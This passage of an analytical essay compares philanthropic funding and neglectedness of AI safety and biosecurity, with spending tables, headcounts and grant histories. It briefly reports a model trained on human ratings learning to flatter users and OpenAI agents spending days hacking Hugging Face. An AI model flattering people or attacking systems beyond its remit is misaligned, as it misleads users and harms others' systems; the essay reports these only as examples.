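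AI researchers disagreed about which assumption was closer to the truth. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey 2017) described the range of opinion Open Philanthropy had encountered. Some researchers thought that making AI do what its operators want was so closely tied to making it useful that developers would solve the problem along the way. Others saw many unsolved problems and no obvious way to start on them. Most were somewhere in between. The first view would mean that every company trying to build a useful AI system was contributing indirectly to safety and that the subject had never been neglected, while the second would mean that hardly any of that work counted as safety work.

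Learning from human feedback shows why safety work is hard to separate from product development. In this training method, people rate an AI system's behaviour, and developers use the ratings to train it further. Dewey welcomed joint research on the method by OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a promising approach to safety. Companies later used it to make their chatbots more helpful. But the method can leave an important safety problem unsolved. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggests in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that it taught one of OpenAI's models to flatter users, presumably because the people rating its answers liked flattery. He gives this as an example of a system learning to please its judges when its developers wanted it to be truthful.

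University research raises the same difficulty. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a 2023 guide to the field, valued academic safety research at $220,000 a year counting only academics connected to effective altruism, and at up to $64 million counting others as well. Its best guess was about $1 million a year, plus $10 million from a temporary National Science Foundation programme that Open Philanthropy partly funded. It also cited an argument that academia contributed about as much as effective altruism did, because universities do so much related research that even a heavily discounted total is large.

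The totals still depend on what counts as AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the 2026 figure. Its "AI resilience" programme covers the safety of AI models, but also cybersecurity, defence against biological threats and AI's effects on young people.

### How the money grew

AI safety became crowded more slowly than Open Philanthropy had feared. In 2017 Dewey said its neglectedness "still looks really high", because few new funders had arrived even though public interest in advanced AI had grown. More than 50 organisations had AI safety projects by then, but many were small.

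Later estimates are harder to compare because they cover different things. An old 80,000 Hours profile put spending at around $100 million a year, including technical and policy work by dedicated organisations and teams. A staff member quoted this figure in reply to OmariZi, a forum user who had asked why 80,000 Hours ranked AI so far above factory farming when the two causes' ratings looked similar. The staff member explained that the causes were about equally neglected and tractable, but that 80,000 Hours ranked AI higher because it thought the scale of the problem was 100 to 1,000 times larger.

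The table gives the main spending estimates, with the score each would receive on the 80,000 Hours neglectedness scale. A two-point fall in the score means spending has risen tenfold.

| Year | Spending | What the estimate covers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Work identified as AI safety | 9.5 |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | The same | 9.0 |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same | 8.4 |
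| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same (forecast) | 8.0 |
| 2019 | $40 million | Donors in effective altruism | 6.8 |
| 2022 | $117 million | Four large funds | 5.9 |
| 2025 | $566 million | Philanthropic funders in the bulletin | 4.5 |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | The same (expected) | 3.5 |

The last two totals are sums of rough figures and count some money twice, because one funder gives to another. The 2026 total also includes $200 million that Longview Philanthropy said it aimed to give, in hiring material it has since removed. Without that $200 million and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, the total is $1.4 billion.

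Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. It said in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety that year. The other funders in the bulletin together expect to give about $850 million. That $850 million alone is nearly 500 times what the whole field spent in 2014.

Companies and governments add to these sums, but their spending is harder to estimate. The 2023 guide put the cost of safety teams at four companies at $32 million a year (range: $19 million to $54 million). This figure came from multiplying guesses about each team's size by typical salaries, then doubling the result to cover other costs. The doubling was based on the accounts of non-profits, which probably spend much less on computing power than companies do, so the guide described the estimate as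 conservative.

In 2016 Karnofsky had found a few interested government funders, but they seemed heavily constrained. Britain's AI Security Institute now runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million with contributions from companies and foundations. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. In the United States, two federal research agencies are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

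### How many people do the work

The number of people working on AI safety has nearly tripled since 2022, while philanthropic funding has grown to nearly five times its 2022 level, although the two funding totals don't cover quite the same funders. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects.

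Government bodies employed a noticeable share of these people. The analysis listed 75 at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. No comparable teams existed in 2015.

The count is approximate. One reader pointed out that it covered people at organisations known for AI safety and probably missed many others, especially in universities. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre worked on the relevant risks. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 workers in one entry and 40 in the other.

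80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. Todd's lower figure of around 1,000 covers only research on aligning and controlling AI systems. He thinks just tens of people work directly on how to stop someone from using AI to concentrate power.

Spending has grown faster than headcount partly because each worker now costs more. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power. In 2016, when several researchers moved from non-profits to DeepMind and OpenAI, AI Impacts calculated that such a move could raise a researcher's measured cost about tenfold without necessarily changing their output. Part of the growth in spending therefore reflects higher prices for the same work.

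A cause can also have plenty of money but too few people. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own work is limited mainly by staff time. But applicants for small grants can face a shortage of money. In 2026 a new scheme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, and the scheme funded 33.

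### Counting money that has not arrived yet

A problem with a distant deadline will also receive whatever other people spend on it before then. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI safety receives $10 million this year and that transformative AI will arrive in ten years. If spending stays level, the field will receive $100 million by then. If spending grows by half each year, it will receive about $1.1 billion. Under logarithmic returns, and if early and late dollars are equally useful, the next dollar is worth only about an eleventh as much in the growing field, a difference that a funder couldn't see from this year's spending alone.

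Early money may be more useful, however, because organisations need time to hire and train people. Coefficient Giving makes this argument for spending faster now, since it thinks a wave of new donors may be coming and wants to build organisations that can use their money well. On this reasoning, future wealth makes work that prepares the field for later donors more valuable, even though it lowers the value of work those donors could easily pay for.

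If AI may become dangerous within a few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks, money that arrives in the 2030s could come too late. A donor should therefore discount future funding by the chance that it arrives after the important decisions are made.

Open Philanthropy also had to separate its own future spending from everybody else's. Much of the growth since 2016 came from its own grants, and this growth did not make its early grants redundant as another donor's plans might have. It still had to ask whether its first million would do more good than its hundredth, but it could decide when to spend each one.

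AI safety projects do not always receive or keep the money funders promise. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, but some recipients had to return their grants after FTX went bankrupt that November. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, announced plans to give AI safety $20 million a year, but the bulletin reports that this seems not to have happened.

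Far more money may now become available. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that donors hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets and could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. Chuzeville's model narrows this estimate by accounting for how much of their wealth donors can sell, how fast they will give it away and which causes they will choose. If AI safety received 2% of the annual spending, for example, it would gain $740 million to $2 billion a year. The upper figure would roughly double its current philanthropic funding.

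### Whether the laboratories covered the ground

Karnofsky warned in 2016 that AI laboratories might end up doing all the useful safety work themselves. At the end of that year, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had about one each.

The 2025 count lists 90 technical safety workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, plus 20 policy workers at OpenAI and DeepMind. At $400,000 to $600,000 per employee, the range the 2023 guide used for the large companies, these 110 people would cost $44 million to $66 million a year. The true figures are probably higher, since the count was incomplete and large experiments require a lot of computing power. On these numbers, the companies employed about 15% of technical safety workers.

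Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Four of the six already had safety staff in the 2025 count, so the agreement may partly formalise existing work. It is also voluntary, and a promise to form a team is weak evidence of how many people will join it or what they will be free to investigate.

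Some work also requires people from outside the companies. When OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research helped investigate independently. A larger safety team at OpenAI could not have provided the same independence. Companies also have little commercial reason to study how governments should restrain them, or how to stop a company from using AI to gain political power.

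Karnofsky's concern may yet come true through the personal fortunes of Anthropic's founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They did not promise it all to AI safety, and its value depends on the share price. Some potential recipients may also refuse it. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to raise about $100 million for AI safety in 2026, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Still, a funder deciding today what nobody else will pay for has to consider how these founders might spend the money.

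### Is AI safety still neglected?

AI safety's neglectedness score on the 80,000 Hours scale fell by about six points between 2014 and 2026. If its importance and tractability had stayed the same, an additional dollar would now do about a thousandth as much good as in 2014. Greater urgency can make up for only part of this drop. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, so becoming certain of it would raise that probability at most tenfold. To make up the remaining factor of a hundred, the problem would have to look far more serious or far easier to solve than it did in 2014.

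This calculation probably exaggerates the fall, because the assumption of logarithmic returns is least reliable when a field is just beginning. Researchers also now have systems they can test and more earlier work to build on. Even so, it would be hard to argue that an ordinary donation to AI safety does as much good today as it did in 2014.

People who argue that AI safety remains neglected usually compare it with spending on AI itself. Todd compares his figure of 1,000 researchers with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies invest each year in more powerful systems. Philanthropic spending on safety in 2026 is less than 1% of that investment. The comparison shows how fast the danger might grow, which makes safety work more urgent, but urgency is part of importance, not neglectedness.

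In 2016, Karnofsky made a more relevant comparison, between the amount of technical safety work and the number of open technical questions. By that standard, a field can grow a lot and still be too small if the questions are hard or new ones keep arising.

The older 80,000 Hours profile gave a 10% chance of a severe, possibly existential, AI catastrophe within a century, and a guess that doubling the effort would cut the most serious risks by about 1%. If these figures still hold at $1.85 billion a year, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, doubling the spending would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. That is equivalent to saving about eight million of the people alive today, at a cost of around $230 per life. By comparison, Todd reports that a good global health charity can save a child's life for about $3,000.

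On these assumptions, AI safety would still be an unusually good use of money, despite receiving far more than before. But if doubling spending reduced the risk by only a tenth as much, and only a tenth of such catastrophes killed everyone, the cost would be $23,000 per life, and global health would be the better choice for anyone who counted only people alive today. Longtermists would judge AI safety more favourably because they also count the generations that extinction would prevent.

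Todd accepts that AI risks have become less neglected since 2015. He now asks whether some stranger problem is in the position AI safety was in then. His example is the treatment of AI systems that might be conscious, which only a handful of people study.

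## The two causes compared in numbers

In 2015, AI safety was about 1,000 times more neglected than biosecurity if government money counts, but biosecurity was nearly four times more neglected if only foundation money counts. Both results come from applying the same formula to figures in Open Philanthropy's cause reports. The calculation starts by assuming that the two causes are equally important and equally tractable, so they differ only in spending.

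### Three counts of biosecurity spending

AI safety had about $5.6 million a year. That is a third of Musk's $10 million, which the Future of Life Institute had to pay out over three years, plus the $1.24 million and roughly $1 million that Karnofsky's staff listed for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. On the neglectedness scale that 80,000 Hours uses, spending of R dollars a year scores

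12 − 2 · log₁₀(R / 100,000)

so AI safety scores about 8.5. The figures for biosecurity come from Open Philanthropy's report on the subject.

| What counts as biosecurity spending | Per year | Score | Comparison with AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American civilian biodefence, 2012 | $5,560 million | 2.5 | AI safety about 1,000 times more neglected |
| Programmes only for biodefence, 2012 | $478 million | 4.6 | AI safety about 85 times more neglected |
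| Skoll Global Threats Fund, 2011 | $1.5 million | 9.6 | Biosecurity nearly 4 times more neglected |

The largest count is about 3,700 times the smallest, a difference of seven points. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking once two problems are four points apart. The choice of count alone can therefore change the result from a confident lead for AI safety to a narrow lead for biosecurity.

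The gaps would be smaller for a large donor. Under logarithmic returns, $100 million would do about 165 times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity on the whole-budget count, down from 1,000 times. On the foundation count, biosecurity's advantage would fall from nearly four times to about 1.4 times.

### The break-even condition

Write S for importance, k for tractability and R for spending, with b for biosecurity and a for AI safety. The next dollar does more good in biosecurity if

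(S_b · k_b) / (S_a · k_a) > R_b / R_a

For biosecurity to rank above AI safety, its importance multiplied by its tractability must therefore be more than 1,000 times AI safety's if all biodefence money counts (a deficit of 6 points in scores), and more than 85 times if only the specialised programmes count (3.9 points). If only foundation money counts, biosecurity has a lead of 1.1 points and ranks higher unless AI safety's product is at least 3.7 times as large.

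The thousandfold condition is almost impossible to meet. In its reply to OmariZi, 80,000 Hours put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the cut in risk from doubling the effort at 1%. If such a catastrophe would mean extinction, a pandemic that was certain to cause extinction would be ten times as important. If doubling biodefence spending would also remove the whole danger, biosecurity would be 100 times as tractable. Both assumptions would have to hold just for biosecurity to draw level with AI safety.

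When Berger ranked biosecurity first in June 2014, Musk had not yet made his gift. The two AI institutes had only about $2.2 million between them, so the ratio was closer to 2,500. Berger cannot have been applying this formula to total spending while assuming roughly equal tractability. His ranking makes more sense on the foundation count.

Published probability estimates can stand in for importance, though those for biology vary enormously. Lewis's 2020 profile for 80,000 Hours quotes a 2008 survey with a median estimate of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, and models by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that give between 0.00016% and 0.014% per century. Compared with 10% for AI, the survey estimate implies that AI is five times as important. That factor is much smaller than the 85-fold or 1,000-fold gap in spending, but just large enough to cancel biosecurity's lead on the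 foundation count. The models imply that AI is at least 700 times as important, a factor larger than the 85-fold gap and possibly larger than the 1,000-fold gap.

### How far to trust the inputs

None of the inputs measures quite what the formula needs, and they come from five different years.

Musk's third is a share of a pledge, and AI Impacts thought the field actually spent $3.3 million in 2015. Using that figure would raise the two government ratios to about 1,700 and 145 and reduce biosecurity's lead on the foundation count to about two.

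The two institutes' figures date from 2014 and 2013. Including the Future of Humanity Institute's work on other risks inflates the AI total, while leaving out the three newer organisations lowers it.

The $5.56 billion excludes other governments' spending, so a world total would favour AI safety even more. Replacing the $478 million with the longer-run average of about $1 billion would put the ratio near 180. A scorer who uses either figure should count only the importance of deliberate attacks, so assuming the two causes are equally important favours biosecurity.

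The Skoll figure is the weakest because Open Philanthropy's staff added it up from grants on the fund's 2011 tax return and had nothing more recent. They understood that the Gates Foundation also supported relevant work, but gave no amount. If the Sloan Foundation had stayed in the field at its average of about $4 million a year, foundation spending on biosecurity would have been about $5.5 million, almost exactly the same as the total for AI safety. If the Rockefeller Foundation's surveillance programme, at about $5 million a year, were added to Skoll's money instead, AI safety would be slightly more neglected than biosecurity.

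An error of a factor of two changes a score by only 0.6 points. Even several such errors in the same direction leave AI safety far ahead on either government count. They can easily reverse the order on the foundation count, where the lead is small and one foundation supplies the entire total.

### Counting indirect effort on both sides

The thousandfold ratio depends on counting every dollar of the $5.56 billion as equal to a dollar aimed directly at the problem, though most of that money also served other purposes. One reason to value this spending less is that, according to 80,000 Hours' *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy*, existing efforts usually prioritize natural outbreaks over those that human error or malice could cause. Not all of the $478 million was well targeted at catastrophic risk either, but treating it as direct effort shows how the adjustment works.

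The AI total, by contrast, includes no indirect effort. One part of known size is the $195 million that the US National Science Foundation spent in 2015 on research into information and intelligent systems. The last column of the table adds this money, discounted at the same rate as the indirect biodefence money, to AI safety's $5.6 million.

| Value of an indirect dollar | Effective biosecurity spending | Ratio, discounting biosecurity only | Ratio, treating both causes alike |
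|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a direct dollar | $5,560 million | 1,000 | 28 |
| A tenth | $986 million | 180 | 39 |
| A hundredth | $529 million | 95 | 70 |
| Nothing | $478 million | 85 | 85 |

If a dollar of indirect spending counts for a tenth of a dollar of direct spending, the gap shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to about 180, or from 6 points to 4.5. It shrinks much further if the same discount is applied to both causes. AI safety is then between 28 and 85 times more neglected, depending on the discount, so most of the thousandfold gap came from counting related work for biosecurity but not for AI safety. Adding the AI research that technology companies paid for would narrow the gap further.

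However, there is no strong reason to discount both causes equally. A hospital's isolation ward would be of some use in almost any pandemic, while research on searching databases may do nothing to keep an advanced AI system under control. Someone who valued indirect biodefence money at a tenth and indirect AI research at a thousandth would get a ratio of about 170.

The foundation count also needs a correction because it leaves out government money. If a government dollar does as much good as one of Skoll's, then doubling Skoll's $1.5 million increases the total effort by only 0.03%. Biosecurity's tractability score would then have to fall by 6.8 points, eliminating its lead and restoring nearly all of AI's advantage on the whole-budget count. The foundation count can go uncorrected only if foundations do something that government money does not, such as paying for independent advice on how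 governments spend.

### The scores that 80,000 Hours gave

80,000 Hours first placed AI at the top of its list in 2016, according to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. A summary of that year's results, *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, reports that AI rated over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest of ten areas. Only AI, promoting effective altruism and research on priorities were "recommended", while the other seven were "sometimes recommended". The summary does not give a score for each area.

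*Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, a critical essay by Sadoff, a Harvard student, lists AI's component scores in 2018 as 15 out of 16 for scale, 7 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability, a total of 26. According to 80,000 Hours' conversion table, that total means one more person working on AI safety would reduce existential risk by about one in a million, though 80,000 Hours advises against relying on such absolute figures.

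The neglectedness score does not match the spending reported with it. Sadoff quotes spending of $9 million a year, which would score about 8 on the published scale, whereas a score of 7 corresponds to about $32 million. Sadoff also gives the maximum as 10, while the published scale runs to 12. The organisation may have used a different version of the scale, or lowered the score to allow for effort it could not measure.

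Sadoff objects that 80,000 Hours did not explain its 10% chance of catastrophe and that a 1% reduction in the risk is too small to bother with. The first objection is fair, because the result depends on that estimate. The second leaves out the cost, which on the same estimates is around $230 per life at 2026 spending and a little over $1 per life for doubling a $9 million field. A critic who thinks the reduction isn't worth funding has to dispute those estimates.

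Sadoff gives no scores for biosecurity, but the published scales allow a rough reconstruction. 80,000 Hours gives eliminating the risks of nuclear war and pandemics together as its example of a scale score of 16. If each contributed half, pandemics would score about 15.4, slightly more than AI's 15. A more cautious assumption is that biosecurity matches AI's scores of 15 for scale and 4 for solvability. Its total would then be 21.5 counting the whole 2012 biodefence budget, 23.6 counting only the specialised programmes, and 28.6 counting only foundation money. AI, with a total of 26, would rank confidently above biosecurity in the first case, but the other two would be close calls.

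The 2016 and 2018 results are not strictly comparable, because 80,000 Hours stopped counting indirect effort under neglectedness in February 2017. If the scorer lowered solvability to compensate, biosecurity's total should have stayed about the same.

Two later profiles can be compared directly, though they give their ratings in words. Lewis's profile for 80,000 Hours rates work on catastrophic biological risks as "somewhat neglected" and "moderately tractable", with potential for a "very large positive impact". The AI summary quoted to OmariZi uses the same three phrases. The sums behind "somewhat neglected" were roughly $1 billion for biosecurity, after Lewis's adjustment for quality, and $100 million for AI. This tenfold difference amounts to two points, which 80,000 Hours would treat as a close call.

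Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* puts spending on AI risk at about $50 million in 2020. Lewis's figure for biosecurity from the same year, $1 billion, is 20 times as much. Neglectedness still favoured AI safety, but biosecurity would have made up the difference if it had been 20 times as important or tractable.

80,000 Hours kept AI in first place throughout. A staff member told OmariZi that the list was ordered partly by overall judgement, so the neglectedness scores were never meant to determine the order alone. The organisation's estimates of scale also favour AI. It now puts the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe over the next century at no more than about 1 in 100, a tenth of its older figure for a severe AI catastrophe. This difference between the estimates adds two points to AI's lead, as much as the tenfold difference in spending does.

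### The calculation in 2026

Philanthropic funders expect to give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026, roughly 330 times as much as in 2015, which lowers its neglectedness score from 8.5 to 3.5. By the largest estimates of biosecurity spending, AI safety is still the more neglected cause, but by a much smaller margin.

| What counts as biosecurity spending | Per year | Comparison with AI safety |
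|---|---|---|
| World spending on preventing and limiting outbreaks, 2024 | $130 billion | AI safety about 70 times more neglected |
| American biodefence, 2026 | $27 billion | AI safety about 15 times more neglected |
| Lewis's $1 billion, increased by 60% | $1.6 billion | Biosecurity slightly more neglected |

The 60% increase in the last row is 80,000 Hours' figure for the growth in American biodefence spending from 2019 to 2026. Nobody has repeated Lewis's adjustment for quality, and spending elsewhere may have grown at a different rate.

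If we count all American biodefence spending, biosecurity's importance multiplied by its tractability must now be about 15 times AI safety's for biosecurity to rank higher, down from 1,000 times in 2015. The gap is now 2.3 points, so the comparison is close. This probably still overstates the difference, because the $27 billion covers more kinds of spending than the 2012 total did. If the 2012 total had also grown by 60%, to about $8.9 billion, AI safety would be about five times more neglected than biosecurity.

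Judged by foundation funding, the neglectedness argument favours biosecurity more strongly now than it did in 2015. Even if effective altruist donors had increased their biosecurity funding tenfold from the $41 million they gave in 2019, AI safety would still receive more than four times as much.

The AI total also leaves out spending by companies and governments, while the large biosecurity totals consist mostly of public money. If companies invested $200 billion a year in AI and 1% of it did as much for safety per dollar as deliberate safety work, AI safety's total would rise by $2 billion and the gap would shrink from 15-fold to about sevenfold.

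The gap in staff is also small. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI and many thousands work on pandemics in general. If those were 3,000 and 10,000 people, AI would score about 5 and pandemics about 4 on its separate scale for staff. 80,000 Hours uses the lower of the money and staff scores, on the assumption that it reflects where most of the resources are. In 2026 the money score is lower for both causes, but someone choosing a career may care more about the number of colleagues. On that measure, with these assumed figures, AI safety would be only about three times more neglected than pandemic work as a whole.

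## Where the grants went

Open Philanthropy committed more staff time to AI than to any other cause in 2016, but donors in effective altruism still gave biosecurity and AI almost equal sums between 2017 and 2019. In the 2020s, biosecurity grants dipped for a few years while AI grants grew several times over.

If money moved from biosecurity to AI safety, biosecurity grants should have fallen while AI safety grants rose. AI safety grants could also have grown faster without any cut to biosecurity. Or biosecurity may have missed out on grants it would have received if the funder had never taken up AI safety. Those losses are the hardest to measure, because grant records include only the grants that were made.

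Open Philanthropy's public database records the full amount of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded, so one large grant can make that year's funding look unusually high. For the early period, averages over several years are a better guide to the level of funding.

| Period | Biosecurity | AI | Biosecurity's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019, average per year | $41 million | $40 million | 51% |
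| 2020–2023, average per year | $17–25 million | about $50 million | 25–33% |
| 2024 | $30 million | $168 million | 15% |
| 2025 | $65 million | $351 million | 16% |
| 2026 | over $150 million so far | over $1 billion expected | about 13% |

The first row is Todd's estimate for all donors in effective altruism, most of whose money came from Open Philanthropy. The second is calculated from the funder's running totals, as explained below. The last three rows are Coefficient Giving's own figures. The 2026 row covers part of a year for biosecurity but a full year for AI, so it understates biosecurity's share.

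### The first large grants

In early 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $16 million over three years to Tom Inglesby's centre, which had just moved from Pittsburgh to Johns Hopkins University. That grant alone met Karnofsky's goal of $10 million for biosecurity in the year after April 2016. It came to about $5.3 million a year, close to the centre's entire budget in 2013.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, also over three years. This was nearly twice the size of the Johns Hopkins grant, so anyone looking only at 2017 might conclude that AI funding had already overtaken biosecurity funding.

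In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins centre another $19.5 million over three years. It also gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute that focused on AI at first. Counting the Georgetown grant as AI funding adds $18 million to AI's yearly average for 2017 to 2019, almost half of Todd's figure for the whole cause. The near-tie between the causes therefore depends on how one classifies a few grants.

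Up to 2023, Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was about $1.67 million, but the typical grant was much smaller, with a median of $257,000.

Straight lines fitted to the database's yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 show biosecurity grants rising by about $3.9 million a year after inflation, and AI grants by $3.1 million. Grants for scientific research supporting biosecurity, which the funder listed separately, rose by another $1.6 million a year. The lines explain only about 40% of the variation in either cause, and a general "Longtermism" category grew faster than both. Even so, the trend suggests that the funder was not withdrawing from biosecurity in favour of AI.

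### Money and people in 2019

Todd made his estimate for 80,000 Hours by averaging Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019 and adding rough guesses about other donors. He left out donors who did not identify with effective altruism, such as the Gates Foundation, because including them could have added billions of dollars for pandemic prevention, global health and climate change. AI and biosecurity each received about 10% of the $416 million total, while global health received 44%.

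He warned that all the figures were extremely rough and that he had not checked them with the people involved. The $1 million gap between the two causes is therefore not meaningful, but his figures would have to be badly wrong to obscure a large shift of money from biosecurity to AI.

People were divided much less evenly than grants. A 2019 survey asked members of the movement which problems they were working on. Todd scaled the answers to allow for people who named several causes, and found that 18% of the most engaged respondents worked on AI and 4% on biosecurity. He applied these percentages to his estimate of the movement's size and got about 430 people working on AI and 96 on biosecurity.

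Biosecurity therefore had about $430,000 a year for each of these people, compared with about $93,000 for AI. Todd described biosecurity as heavy on funding and AI as balanced. The difference probably arose partly because biosecurity grants could go to established centres whose staff were outside the movement and did not appear in the survey.

To combine money with labour, Todd valued a year's work at $100,000. On that basis, AI received $83 million of resources and biosecurity $51 million. He thought the $100,000 figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. At $10,000 a year the two causes would be nearly level, and at $1 million AI would have more than three times as much. Whether effective altruism already favoured AI in 2019 therefore depends on how a year's work is valued in money.

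Todd also compared the actual division of resources with what leading members of the movement wanted. At a 2020 meeting, they thought AI should receive 28% of all resources, when it was receiving about 13%, and biosecurity 9%, when it was receiving 8%. Staff of longtermist organisations were heavily represented at the meeting, but a similar survey in 2019 produced much the same answers.

These leaders wanted AI's share to double but did not want the increase to come from biosecurity. They thought global health should get 9% of resources instead of the 30% it had. Todd hoped the other causes would reach their target shares by growing, without global health necessarily losing money.

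### A dip in the early 2020s

Open Philanthropy had published about $191 million of biosecurity grants by February 2024, and its *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* lists 16 more, worth over $36 million. Subtracting Todd's $41 million a year for 2017 to 2019 leaves between $68 million and $104 million for all other years, depending on whether his figure already included the science grants. Almost all of that was granted from 2020 to 2023, an average of roughly $17 million to $25 million a year.

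Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants totaled about $336 million by the end of 2023. The same subtraction leaves about $50 million a year for 2020 to 2023. Todd's averages include a little money from other donors, so this method slightly understates what Open Philanthropy gave to each cause in the later years.

These are the only years in which biosecurity grants appear to have fallen while AI grants rose. This pattern comes closest to the shift in funding that the common account describes, but it began about four years after Karnofsky made his case for AI.

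The fall in biosecurity grants is probably smaller than it looks. Most of the $19.5 million that Johns Hopkins received in 2019 was for work in 2020 to 2022. Spreading the grant over the years it covered lowers the earlier biosecurity average to about $35 million a year and raises the later one to between $21 million and $29 million. The later average is still lower, but at the top of that range the difference is only about $6 million a year.

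Open Philanthropy was still presenting neglectedness as a reason to support biosecurity years after it had supposedly become a reason to leave the field. *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, the programme's public page from the time when its grants had passed $200 million, reports "relatively little philanthropic support in this area" and describes a role for philanthropy distinct from government's. Berger had used much the same argument when he ranked biosecurity first in 2014.

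### Rapid growth from 2024

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI and $30 million to biosecurity. Biosecurity received roughly $11 million less than in 2017 to 2019, and prices had risen by more than a fifth since 2019. Nearly all of the gap between the two causes came from new money for AI. Even if the whole $11 million had moved to AI, it would explain less than a tenth of AI's growth over that period.

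It is unclear when AI funding pulled ahead, because the public record leaves out many grants. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* includes an estimate of $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2024. Open Philanthropy's own figure is more than two and a half times as high, but it covers security and field-building as well as technical research, and may include grants that were never published. If earlier records were equally incomplete, AI received far more than $50 million a year between 2020 and 2023 and pulled ahead sooner than the table suggests.

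The published total for biosecurity is also incomplete, but by less. A copy of the programme's page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 lists over $260 million. The $191 million published by February 2024 plus the funder's figures for 2024 and 2025 comes to about $286 million.

Grants to the two causes grew at almost the same rate after 2024. Both slightly more than doubled in 2025, with biosecurity growing a little faster. AI grants are on course to reach about six times their 2024 level in 2026. Biosecurity grants had already reached five times their 2024 level when the funder published its figures, shortly after the end of August. At that pace, biosecurity grants would total $200 million to $225 million for the year, about 17% of the money for the two causes. Nothing in these three years suggests that AI's growth came from biosecurity's budget.

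The difference in dollars still became very large, because AI funding started from a much higher level. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI. That was slightly more than it had committed to AI in all of 2025, and more than the combined total of all the biosecurity grants it had listed by March 2026.

Coefficient Giving could expand both programmes because its budget was growing. In 2025 it increased its total giving by more than 50% and more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts total giving that year at around $1 billion, which implies less than about $670 million in 2024. AI and biosecurity together account for about $218 million of the increase, so the funder's other causes must have gained roughly $100 million.

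*Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), an independent analysis of the grants, reached a similar conclusion. It found that AI grants had risen above their level of the previous five years while other longtermist grants had stayed about the same, and concluded that the AI money was either additional or came from causes outside longtermism. One reader doubted this because several well-known catastrophic-risk research groups had shrunk. But the analysis covered only Open Philanthropy's grants, and most of the "other" longtermist money went to biosecurity, so general research groups could have lost funding without changing the result much.

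Incomplete records can also easily create a false trend. In the analysis's original data, longtermist grants fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, and its author concluded that giving across the movement was in steady decline. The author withdrew that conclusion after adding other funders and unpublished grants. Another reader warned that the database might be missing up to half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

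### Grants that biosecurity might have received

Biosecurity's share of Open Philanthropy's total budget can be used to estimate the funding the field never received. Most of the $41 million a year that Todd estimated went to biosecurity came from Open Philanthropy, which was giving $260 million a year at the time.

| Share of the funder's total giving | 2017–2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
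| Biosecurity | about 15% | about 4.5% | about 6.5% |
| AI | about 15% | about 25% | about 35% |

If biosecurity had kept its 15% share, it would have received about $100 million in 2024 and $150 million in 2025. It received $30 million and $65 million, a shortfall of about $155 million over the two years. If the baseline is instead equal funding for the two causes, the shortfall is $138 million in 2024 and $286 million in 2025.

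Neither comparison shows that AI was responsible. A programme's share of a growing budget can fall because its staff cannot find enough good grants, and some evidence suggests that biosecurity had this difficulty early on. Zabel (2018), in *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, described a new scheme to pay for graduate study and internships for people interested in catastrophic biological risks. It had accepted six applicants. The staff had not decided whether to repeat it, and were unsure how much a shortage of money was holding people back.

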